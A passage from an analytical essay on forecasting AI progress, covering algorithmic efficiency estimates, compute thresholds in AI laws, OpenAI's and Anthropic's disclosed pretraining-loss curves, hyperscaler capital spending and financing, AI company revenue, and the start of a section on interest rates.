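Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. C, D and α take the values that best fit 1,324 actual scores. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

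GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues fitted the scale without using dates or compute, so they didn't build this steady trend into it.

The next step is to work out how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. In its simplest form, the calculation looks like this:

capability = a × log10(training FLOP) + b × years + constant

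The coefficient a is how much a tenfold increase in compute adds to capability when methods stay the same, and b is how much a year of better methods adds when compute stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.4 and b is 0.31. A year of better methods then adds as much as 0.31 ÷ 0.4 = 0.775 of a tenfold increase in compute, which is equivalent to using about six times as much compute (10^0.775 ≈ 6). The real analysis, which Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* summarises, also gave a factor of about six, meaning that each year a developer needed only about a sixth as much training compute to reach the same capability.

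The threefold and sixfold estimates differ partly because the first is based on text prediction and the second on benchmark scores. A model learns to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training. Benchmark scores also reflect later stages, especially reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Companies put far more effort into RL after 2023, so an estimate based on text prediction in earlier models would have missed much of the later progress.

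Neither number is very firm. In the sixfold estimate, "better software" covers anything that raised scores without adding training compute, including better data and perhaps practice on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. The leading models also tended to get bigger each year, so the effects of time and compute are hard to separate. Many of the compute figures are also outsiders' guesses. If analysts overestimated the compute used in recent training runs by more than in older ones, efficiency has been rising faster than they calculated.

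Companies can measure their own progress more directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of how they probably do it. A company uses 10^25 FLOP for its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 for its best in 2026. From its records of how the 2025 methods improved with scale, it calculates that matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP. The gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3 times. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold annual gains, and guesses that companies calculated them this way.

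Rates can look even higher when a developer is catching up with an existing model. The follower knows the goal can be reached, can use published methods, and may be able to learn directly from the leader's model. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a well-known example. According to Josephson, its final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, had taken 30.84 million hours on H100s, about 11 times as many.

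An elevenfold saving every five months would compound to more than 300-fold in a year, which is far too fast to be a general rate of progress. Part of the saving comes from DeepSeek's "mixture of experts" design, which runs only a small part of the network for each word, whereas Meta's model ran the whole network every time. The comparison is also between an unusually efficient follower and a leader that used a lot of compute, so it is weak evidence of how fast the leaders themselves are improving. But it is a reasonable warning of how little compute someone else might need to reproduce a capability. 2,000 chips could have completed DeepSeek's run in about two months.

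### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose some worrying capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today, which would occupy about 30,000 H100s for a little over three months. If efficiency keeps improving, the requirement falls quickly:

| | Sixfold gains a year | H100s needed | Threefold gains a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | 30,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 30,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,000 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,000 |
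| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 830 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,300 |

With the newest chips, the equivalent of 830 H100s would draw less than a megawatt. Epoch AI's survey already misses many sites a hundred times that size.

Algorithmic progress matters for the law as well as for forecasting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25. That tenfold reduction would offset about 15 months of algorithmic progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it improves threefold.

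A fixed compute threshold could still be useful if the most capable models always used the most compute, because the models that fell below it would only match older ones. Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on that assumption.

### Two companies publish their loss curves

The disclosure was part of an exchange that began on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published a measure of progress that leading companies had treated as a secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) an enormous amount of data. The measure of how well it does this is called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I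 really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including "chocolate". Over a long text,

loss = − average of ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the word, or fragment of a word, that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI tested its models on code of its own that it had kept out of their training data. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of about 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right answer. For an unreleased model from November 2026, the loss was 0.732 and the typical probability about 48%.

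Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, and to 0.68 in four.

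The sharp bend may not be entirely real. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen code to test on. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The lack of compute data matters more here. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against training FLOP. Without the FLOP figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from bigger runs.

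On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't depend on the RL that follows. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article, gives the numbers for individual models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the Rosetta Stone scale but uses different units:

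| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The first four models are OpenAI's. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to RL. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but worse at almost everything the index is meant to measure. Anthropic's three Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

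The two companies' losses can't be compared, because the companies tested on different data. Anthropic also divides text into more pieces per word, which lowers the loss on each piece (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for the Sonnet models, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released. By November, Anthropic was internally using an unreleased model that had a loss of 0.225 and a capability score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

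When loss falls faster, capability doesn't necessarily speed up as much. METR found that the capability index had not sped up nearly as much as OpenAI's loss. No one knows how low loss can go, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki acknowledges this as a weakness of the measure. Some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, so loss must have a floor, and a small improvement near it might matter more than a large one further away.

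### Training runs smaller than outsiders thought

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, often considerably less, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, so total training compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss. A developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

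*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic on social media that the figure includes RL. A small pretraining run followed by an enormous amount of uncounted RL therefore can't explain it.

The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, argued in a reply to backslashN that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. But Nesov, a careful outsider, also halved an earlier guess for the Claude Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000. In FLOP, the earlier guess was about four times too high, because it also assumed that Anthropic trained with faster, less precise arithmetic.

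Some of these runs would barely show up in the company's accounts. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the chip prices and utilisation rates that Denain and Wu considered for older Nvidia chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost between $120 million and $560 million, or roughly 1% to 6% of that quarter's spending. The run would not stand out physically either, because Colossus 2 would finish it in about two days if it could devote its whole capacity to the run at 40% of peak speed.

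### Computation that the training total leaves out

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student benefits from the teacher's training, but its training compute total doesn't include the teacher's. If the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and the student 10^24, the student's total leaves out 99% of the compute used to train the two models. A company can distil its own large models into cheaper ones, and Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 may partly be a product of such distillation. A company can also collect answers from a competitor's model over the internet, and then it needs no chips for the teacher.

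A student model that only copies its teacher will usually remain somewhat less capable, so distillation is more likely to spread a capability to new developers than to advance the frontier. An analyst who uses training compute to estimate how many developers could soon have a dangerous model needs to account for distillation, but can mostly ignore it when estimating when the first such model will appear.

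Developers can also use more computation when running a model. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can have any model try a problem many times. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 20% of attempts, and a program can check whether an answer is right. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, with no additional training compute.

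Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavy use of RL arrived. Because the two arrived together, the index can't show how much each contributed. Reasoning models still need chips for the extra computation they do each time someone uses them. A company that wanted thousands of copies of such a model working on AI research would need many chips, even if it had trained the model on few.

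### Why compute still matters

Many of the best algorithms help only at large scale. Josephson estimates that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, improved large models as much as a 10- to 50-fold increase in compute would have, but helped little at small scale. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, also looked unimpressive when researchers tried it on small models in 2019, but later became important in much larger ones. Josephson roughly estimates that such advances account for perhaps 99% of all algorithmic gains so far. This figure is uncertain because it rests on a reading of the literature and on experiments that used one tiny model and measured only pretraining loss.

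The sixfold estimate comes from frontier models, and the same methods might improve efficiency less in a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If so, the lower rows of the threshold table are too pessimistic.

Davidson shows how a company could correct for this. In the earlier example, it would train a model with the 2026 methods but only the 2025 amount of compute, 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, the gain is 2.5 times, compared with 3.3 before the correction. Davidson thinks the difference in practice is probably small, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. The correction matters most when estimating whether progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

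Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas, and a method that works only at scale needs a fairly large test. Davidson has objected that algorithmic progress didn't slow down even as frontier-sized runs became rarer, which suggests that researchers can learn enough from smaller ones. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers could get. This seems right, but it also means that discovery may need much less compute than a record-breaking run.

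*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, models AI progress on the assumption that better algorithms depend on spending on compute. In the model, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so a slowdown in compute growth would eventually slow both training and the discovery of new methods. This result isn't evidence against an acceleration driven by software alone, because the model's assumptions rule one out. Growth in time horizons has also sped up recently while growth in chip sales has not, which fits the model somewhat poorly, though the leading companies' computing power may have grown faster than the total.

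Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with the small training runs, because final runs seem to use only a minority of a company's research compute. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, according to You, which suggests that the company still depends on it.

### What a compute figure can still tell an outsider

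A site's chip count limits the physical compute a training run there can use in a given time. Horinger, with about 81,000 H100e, could perform roughly 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months at 40% of peak speed. An outsider can therefore rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP there in that time, but not a run larger than those used to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. A site much smaller than the world's largest may still be big enough to matter.

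To draw conclusions about capability from the ceiling on compute, an outsider has to specify a date and a range for the rate of algorithmic progress. If a company keeps the same chips for two years, its effective compute rises ninefold at threefold annual gains and 36-fold at sixfold gains. The ratio between the high and low estimates doubles each year, even if the chip count is exact. Methods that a company has discovered but not yet used add to the uncertainty, because it could apply several at once and produce a sudden jump in capability without buying anything.

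Chip counts are a better guide when comparing companies on the same date, because many methods spread from one company to another. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a tenfold advantage in chips is worth about 15 months of algorithmic progress. A company that far behind in chips would need a very long lead in secret methods to catch up through better algorithms alone. If the advantage is only twofold or threefold, the company with fewer chips could easily be the more capable one.

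Total research computing is also a better indicator than the size of the largest training run. If a leading company lost access to most of its chips, its experiments would slow down regardless of its methods. But smaller training runs are no longer very reassuring, because a company whose algorithms were improving quickly might also choose them.

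## What capital spending and AI revenue reveal

An AI company needs chips however good its algorithms are, and most of the money for them passes through a few publicly traded companies that must publish accounts every quarter. These companies' capital spending depends on what executives expect from AI, whereas their revenue comes from what customers already think is worth buying.

### From a board's decision to a working data centre

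Capital spending is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. When a board approves a large data centre, the company may soon tell investors to expect higher spending, and it signs contracts for land, electricity and equipment. But the cash figure for capital spending doesn't change until the company pays. A large US company then has up to 40 days after the end of the quarter to file its accounts, which combine this payment with its other capital spending that quarter.

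Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks make up about two-thirds of a data center's cost. Companies pay for them last, so they spend most of the money when the site is nearly ready. A jump in capital spending therefore mostly signals chips that will be running within months. Construction spending, which the US Census Bureau publishes monthly, gives earlier notice. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a gap between the two. If capital spending keeps rising while construction levels off, builders may have run into shortages, or companies may be moving money from buildings to software and running costs.

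Capital spending lowers profits much more slowly than it lowers cash. If a company buys $100 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it has $100 billion less in the bank, but it subtracts only $20 billion a year from its profits. If the chips turn out to be obsolete after three years, it has to subtract the remaining $40 billion at once.

Executives approve capital spending on data centers because they expect customers to want more computing or fear losing customers to a rival that builds more. Neither reason requires human-level AI to be close. Google's executives can look at their company's unreleased models before setting a budget, but a company that mainly rents out computers may know little about AI progress beyond what its customers tell it.

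### How much the largest companies spend

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals for the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud computing businesses. The 2026 figure is partly a forecast because the year isn't over. The last column is a crude estimate of AI spending, which assumes that all other spending has stayed at the 2023 total:

| Year | Capital spending | Growth | Amount above 2023 |
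|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | | |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 56% | $87 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 73% | $262 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 87% | $623 billion |

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

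Analysts did not foresee this much capital spending. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Their forecast for 2028 rose from below $600 billion in December 2025 to above $1 trillion by the following July, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

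Analysts made such large revisions because they had expected spending growth to slow, and it didn't. The revisions don't necessarily mean that something had changed inside the AI companies, since spending in early 2026 was almost exactly on a simple trend line. In February, Epoch AI extended the growth since GPT-4's release in 2023 and projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter. The actual figure was $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

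The forecasts in Vanguard's chart still show growth in capital spending slowing, with spending reaching about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Forecasters who expected AI to transform the economy by 2030 would not predict such a plateau, but given the past year's revisions, these long-range forecasts deserve little weight.

### What the totals include and leave out

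Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, for example, and every cloud company has to replace ordinary servers. The companies don't publish a clean split, so economists often extend the trend from before 2023 and treat anything above it as AI spending. The last column of the table is a simple version of this that assumes other spending stayed flat. If other spending had grown by 15% a year, the AI part in 2026 would be about $543 billion (70% of the total) rather than $623 billion (80%).

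The split also affects whether spending seems to be accelerating. Growth in the total rose from 73% to 87%, but growth in the estimated AI part slowed, from a factor of 3 in 2025 to a factor of 2.4 in 2026. It also slows under the 15% assumption. The total can grow faster simply because the fast-growing part has become a larger share of it. Prices also affect spending, because a company has to spend more for the same computing power when memory chips become more expensive.

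Leasing can make capital spending figures understate investment in AI. A company that leases a data centre pays little cash when it signs, and the developer that builds the site may not publish accounts. Soto and colleagues warn that this problem could grow.

The US Federal Reserve has added up many of these obligations for Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the companies have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started yet. Another $2 trillion or more is in take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered, and residual value guarantees, which are promises to cover the loss if an asset is later worth less than an agreed amount.

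The leases are useful for forecasting because they show capacity that companies have committed to but don't yet have. But the total covers many years of payments. If the average lease lasted 15 years, $1 trillion would be about $67 billion a year, less than a tenth of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026. A company pays on the guarantees only if things go badly. Adding all three to capital spending would greatly exaggerate what the companies plan to build.

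Analysts can also easily count the same chips twice if they add AI developers' spending commitments to their suppliers' capital spending. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing in November 2026. The suppliers have to buy chips to provide that computing, and their own capital spending already includes those purchases.

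### When the cash runs short

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for nearly all of their capital spending with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests anything. Epoch AI found that across Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, capital spending grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while operating cash flow grew about 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That date moves between the second and fourth quarters depending on the starting point chosen for the cash flow trend, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter.

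Companies differ widely in when their capital spending exceeds their operating cash flow. On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had already reached that point, Amazon was about to, and Microsoft wouldn't until late 2028. Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) fell from about $26 billion in the year to March 2025 to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, even though its operating cash flow grew 30%. The trends had Alphabet reaching that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year, but both had negative free cash flow by October 2026, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

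The gap between capital spending and operating cash flow would widen quickly if they kept growing at 70% and 23% a year. If both were $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is close to the trend, then two years later the companies would be spending about $578 billion a quarter and generating $303 billion in operating cash flow. They would need more than $1 trillion a year in outside funding. So either AI starts bringing in cash much faster, investors provide more than any industry has sought before, or spending growth slows within a couple of years.

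Investors have been willing to lend so far. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 up to October, according to Lichtenberg, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026), citing Bank of England figures, reports that the hyperscalers themselves should issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds for the year. The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion.

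All this borrowing makes capital spending a less reliable signal. Spending can now rise because credit is easy, or fall because lenders are nervous about something unrelated to AI. A collapse in construction would be good evidence against an approaching crunch if it happened because customers had stopped wanting AI, but much weaker evidence if the cause was a jump in interest rates.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

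In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. "Circular" refers to technology companies investing in AI companies that then buy their products.

In a hypothetical example, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on renting computers from a cloud company. The cloud company then spends $7 billion of that on chips from the chip maker. The cloud company's reported revenue rises by $10 billion and its capital spending by $7 billion, while the chip maker's reported sales rise by $7 billion. Analysts might treat these three increases as separate signs of demand, even though nobody outside the three companies has bought anything.

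樊 (2026) explains in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve's report, that makers of AI chips often guarantee the resale value of the chips that their customers use as collateral for loans. In these deals, the chip maker or a hyperscaler usually also invests in the customer's equity. If AI disappointed, the chip maker could simultaneously lose sales, the value of its investments and the money it had guaranteed.

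Circular deals are a bigger problem for judging demand from revenue than for counting chips. The chips in the example exist, and the AI company can train models on them regardless of who paid. Some of these deals may be sensible, since a supplier that understands AI may be willing to back a customer that a bank would turn away. An outsider needs to know how much of the AI company's spending its own customers eventually cover.

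### What would be worth spending if full automation were near

Today's spending is enormous by ordinary standards, but it is small compared with what might make sense if AI were about to take over most human work. *GATE* (2025) sets out a model that Epoch AI built to explore this possibility. The model has three linked parts:

1. Investment in chips and research increases the world's effective compute.
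2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and do more of each.
3. Automation raises output, and the economy reinvests part of the gain in AI.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to make people's total consumption over time as valuable as possible, with consumption in the distant future counting for less. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop.

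*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best investment for GATE's planner in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The reasoning is that the world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year and AI could eventually do much of that work, so it is worth spending a great deal to make full automation arrive sooner. The hyperscalers' actual capital spending in 2025 was about a sixtieth of the planner's figure. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion for AI infrastructure over the next five years, about a fifth of what the planner would spend in one year.

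For several reasons, current spending may not show that investors doubt full automation is near, even though we might expect them to spend far more if they believed it was.

A company that automates a job doesn't keep everything society gains from it, so it has less reason to invest than the planner does. This explains little of the gap, because investment in 2025 barely changed when Potlogea and Ho added the effect to the model. When they also added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output. That is still roughly $16 trillion, or 20 times what the hyperscalers will spend in 2026.

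Practical limits probably matter more. On Epoch AI's trends, the five largest spenders take in about $800 billion a year from their operations, and no lender could give them another $15 trillion. The world's chip factories couldn't fill an order that large either. GATE makes rapid expansion more costly, but it doesn't include individual factories, power lines or memory suppliers. The rising price of renting AI chips suggests that some companies would already use more computing power if they could get it, so spending may be well below what they would choose.

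The GATE model could also be wrong. Its default settings predict economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. If that growth is implausible, the investment that produces it is too. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap between the model and reality, and they suggest that investors may see flaws in GATE that its designers have missed. They still take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, rather than concluding that full automation must be far away.

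I think the gap shows only that the people who control most of the money aren't acting as though they were sure both that full automation will arrive within a few years and that they will profit from it. But that would be true in most cases where a crunch was close, particularly if it began with research inside one company that most investors couldn't observe. The gap is about as likely whether or not a crunch is close, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly change anyone's estimate.

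A change in the growth rate of capital spending would be more informative than its level. At 70% growth a year, the hyperscalers' spending would take about six and a half years to rise from $777 billion to $25 trillion. If companies with access to the best unreleased models suddenly began tripling their budgets each year, and were willing to pay much higher prices to get chips sooner, it would be reasonable to ask whether they had seen evidence that a transition was near.

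### Revenue as evidence of useful work

A customer who keeps paying for an AI model has probably found it useful, so revenue is better evidence than capital spending of what AI can do now. But some customers are experimenting, and some are start-ups spending their investors' money. Revenue also depends on a company's market, not just its models. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, even though the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones.

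AI companies often announce an annualised run rate instead of actual revenue. This is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, or what the company would earn in a year if its monthly revenue stayed the same. For a fast-growing company, it can be far more than the company has earned in any year.

Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026 gives something firmer. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue had grown 47% since the second quarter, after growing 144% in the quarter before. The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 follow from those growth rates:

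| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $4.7 billion | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 47% |

There are three honest ways to state this business's annual revenue, and they give very different figures. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion. If revenue grew steadily within the quarter, September would have brought in about $6.4 billion, an annual rate of $77 billion. Actual revenue over the past four quarters was probably around $36 billion, if the missing quarter fell on a smooth path between its neighbours.

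Revenue is 12 times what it was a year ago, but quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would grow 4.7-fold over the next year, which would still be extraordinary for a company of this size but far less than the 35-fold increase that 144% a quarter would have produced. The company's larger size doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because revenue also rose by less in dollars, by about $5.4 billion in the third quarter compared with $6.8 billion in the second.

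One quarter is too little to establish a trend, and slower growth may not mean weaker demand. Anthropic also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company with plenty of spare chips wouldn't need those contracts. Anthropic's revenue exceeded the nearly $10 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure, including computing for research, but didn't cover all its other costs as well.

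OpenAI's figures also suggest that the supply of computing can limit revenue. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that annualised revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. The power capacity of the data centres it used grew at nearly the same pace, so annualised revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. This could mean that OpenAI sold as much as its computers could provide, or that it accurately predicted how much computing it would need.

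Language models read and write text in fragments of words called tokens. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could process was growing 3 to 4 times a year, while demand was growing about 10 times a year, although the two figures are hard to compare directly. Those rates can't both continue for long without higher prices or limits on use. When supply is this tight, an AI company's revenue partly reflects how many chips it could get, and a big improvement in its models might raise prices or lengthen waits before it increased revenue much.

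### What falling prices hide

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and the price of AI has been falling quickly. On five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to measurements summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

If a customer spent $100 on AI last year and wants exactly the same performance today, it now costs about $8. A customer who still spends $100 gets 13 times as much work done, and the AI company's revenue hasn't changed at all. Applying this to Anthropic gives:

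growth in use ≤ growth in revenue × fall in price = 12 × 13 ≈ 156 times

The true figure is almost certainly much lower, because many customers switch to the newest model, which may cost about as much as the old one did when it was new. If all of Anthropic's customers did this and paid the same price per task, they would be using Claude for about 12 times as many tasks, though perhaps harder ones. The 13-fold figure also compares the cheapest ways to reach a certain score, but a company that has built its software around Claude may not switch to a cheaper model every few months. Savings on a mathematics benchmark also may not carry over to office work, where a messy task might take many more tokens.

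Anthropic's spending on computing, which has grown about fourfold a year, suggests a lower ceiling. If the share spent on serving customers stayed the same, and each dollar bought 13 times as much work at last year's standard, Anthropic could have provided about 4 × 13 = 52 times as much of that work as a year earlier. To reach 156 times, it would have had to triple the share spent on serving customers.

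Even a good estimate of how much people use AI wouldn't measure the value of the work it does. As AI gets cheaper, people use it for things that weren't worth paying for before, such as summarising emails they could have skimmed. Prices are also hard to compare, as Soto and colleagues point out, because a better model may cost more per token but use fewer tokens for each task, and large customers often negotiate private discounts.

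The world's capacity to run AI is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents running at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. If most of those agents did useful work for paying customers, AI companies' revenue should reflect it, but revenue would not reveal whether a company was keeping a large number of them for its own research.

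### A bubble or a hidden build-up

Investment bubbles are the most obvious source of false alarms. Companies build too much because they expect demand that never arrives, and until they realise it, their capital spending looks the same as it would before a real transition. The usual comparison is with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The Federal Reserve thinks the pace of AI investment may soon exceed that boom's, according to 樊, although the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow until this year. A crash wouldn't prove that transformative AI was far away. The internet changed the economy after many of the companies that built its networks had failed, and an AI crash would leave many chips that surviving developers could rent cheaply.

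Revenue data could fail to show an approaching transition if a company kept its most capable models for its own work. Internal use earns no revenue, so it appears in the accounts only as a cost. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If a company's researchers used $200 million worth in one quarter, at that pace they would use $1.6 billion worth in the next and $12.8 billion in the one after, which is more than Anthropic's entire computing bill. No company could sustain that growth for long, but its researchers could soon be competing with customers for chips.

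The awkward thing is that a bubble and a hidden build-up could both produce high spending and disappointing revenue. An investor would see a company that had bought too many chips, when in fact it might have found something better to do with them. Other figures could help tell the two apart:

| | Bubble | Build-up of internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in revenue | slows | slows |
| Price of renting chips | falls as chips stand idle | stays high or rises |
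| Terms for customers | discounts, generous limits | higher prices, tighter limits |
| Research costs compared with the cost of serving customers | fall as the company saves cash | rise |

By these tests, the accounts for 2026 don't yet show signs that a bubble has begun to burst. Chip rental prices rose early in the year, and Anthropic was paying extra for computing at short notice. But a shortage would look much the same whether paying customers or a company's own researchers caused it. The last row of the table is the best way to tell these causes apart, but companies' accounts show it only imprecisely. A single line for research can combine computing with salaries, and it needn't show how much of the computing was used for automated research.

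## What interest rates and share prices say about expectations

AI companies publish accounts at most four times a year, but bond and share prices are public and change all day. If investors came to expect a transition within a few years, prices should move as soon as they acted on that belief, well before revenue or jobs changed. It is hard to tell which prices should move, in which direction, and whether investors know anything about AI that governments don't.

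### Why growth and extinction should both raise rates

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that it should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think AI will make everyone rich or kill everyone. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save today. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

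Economists call the formula behind this the Ramsey rule. With the risk of death written separately, it is:

real interest rate = impatience + risk of death + aversion parameter × growth

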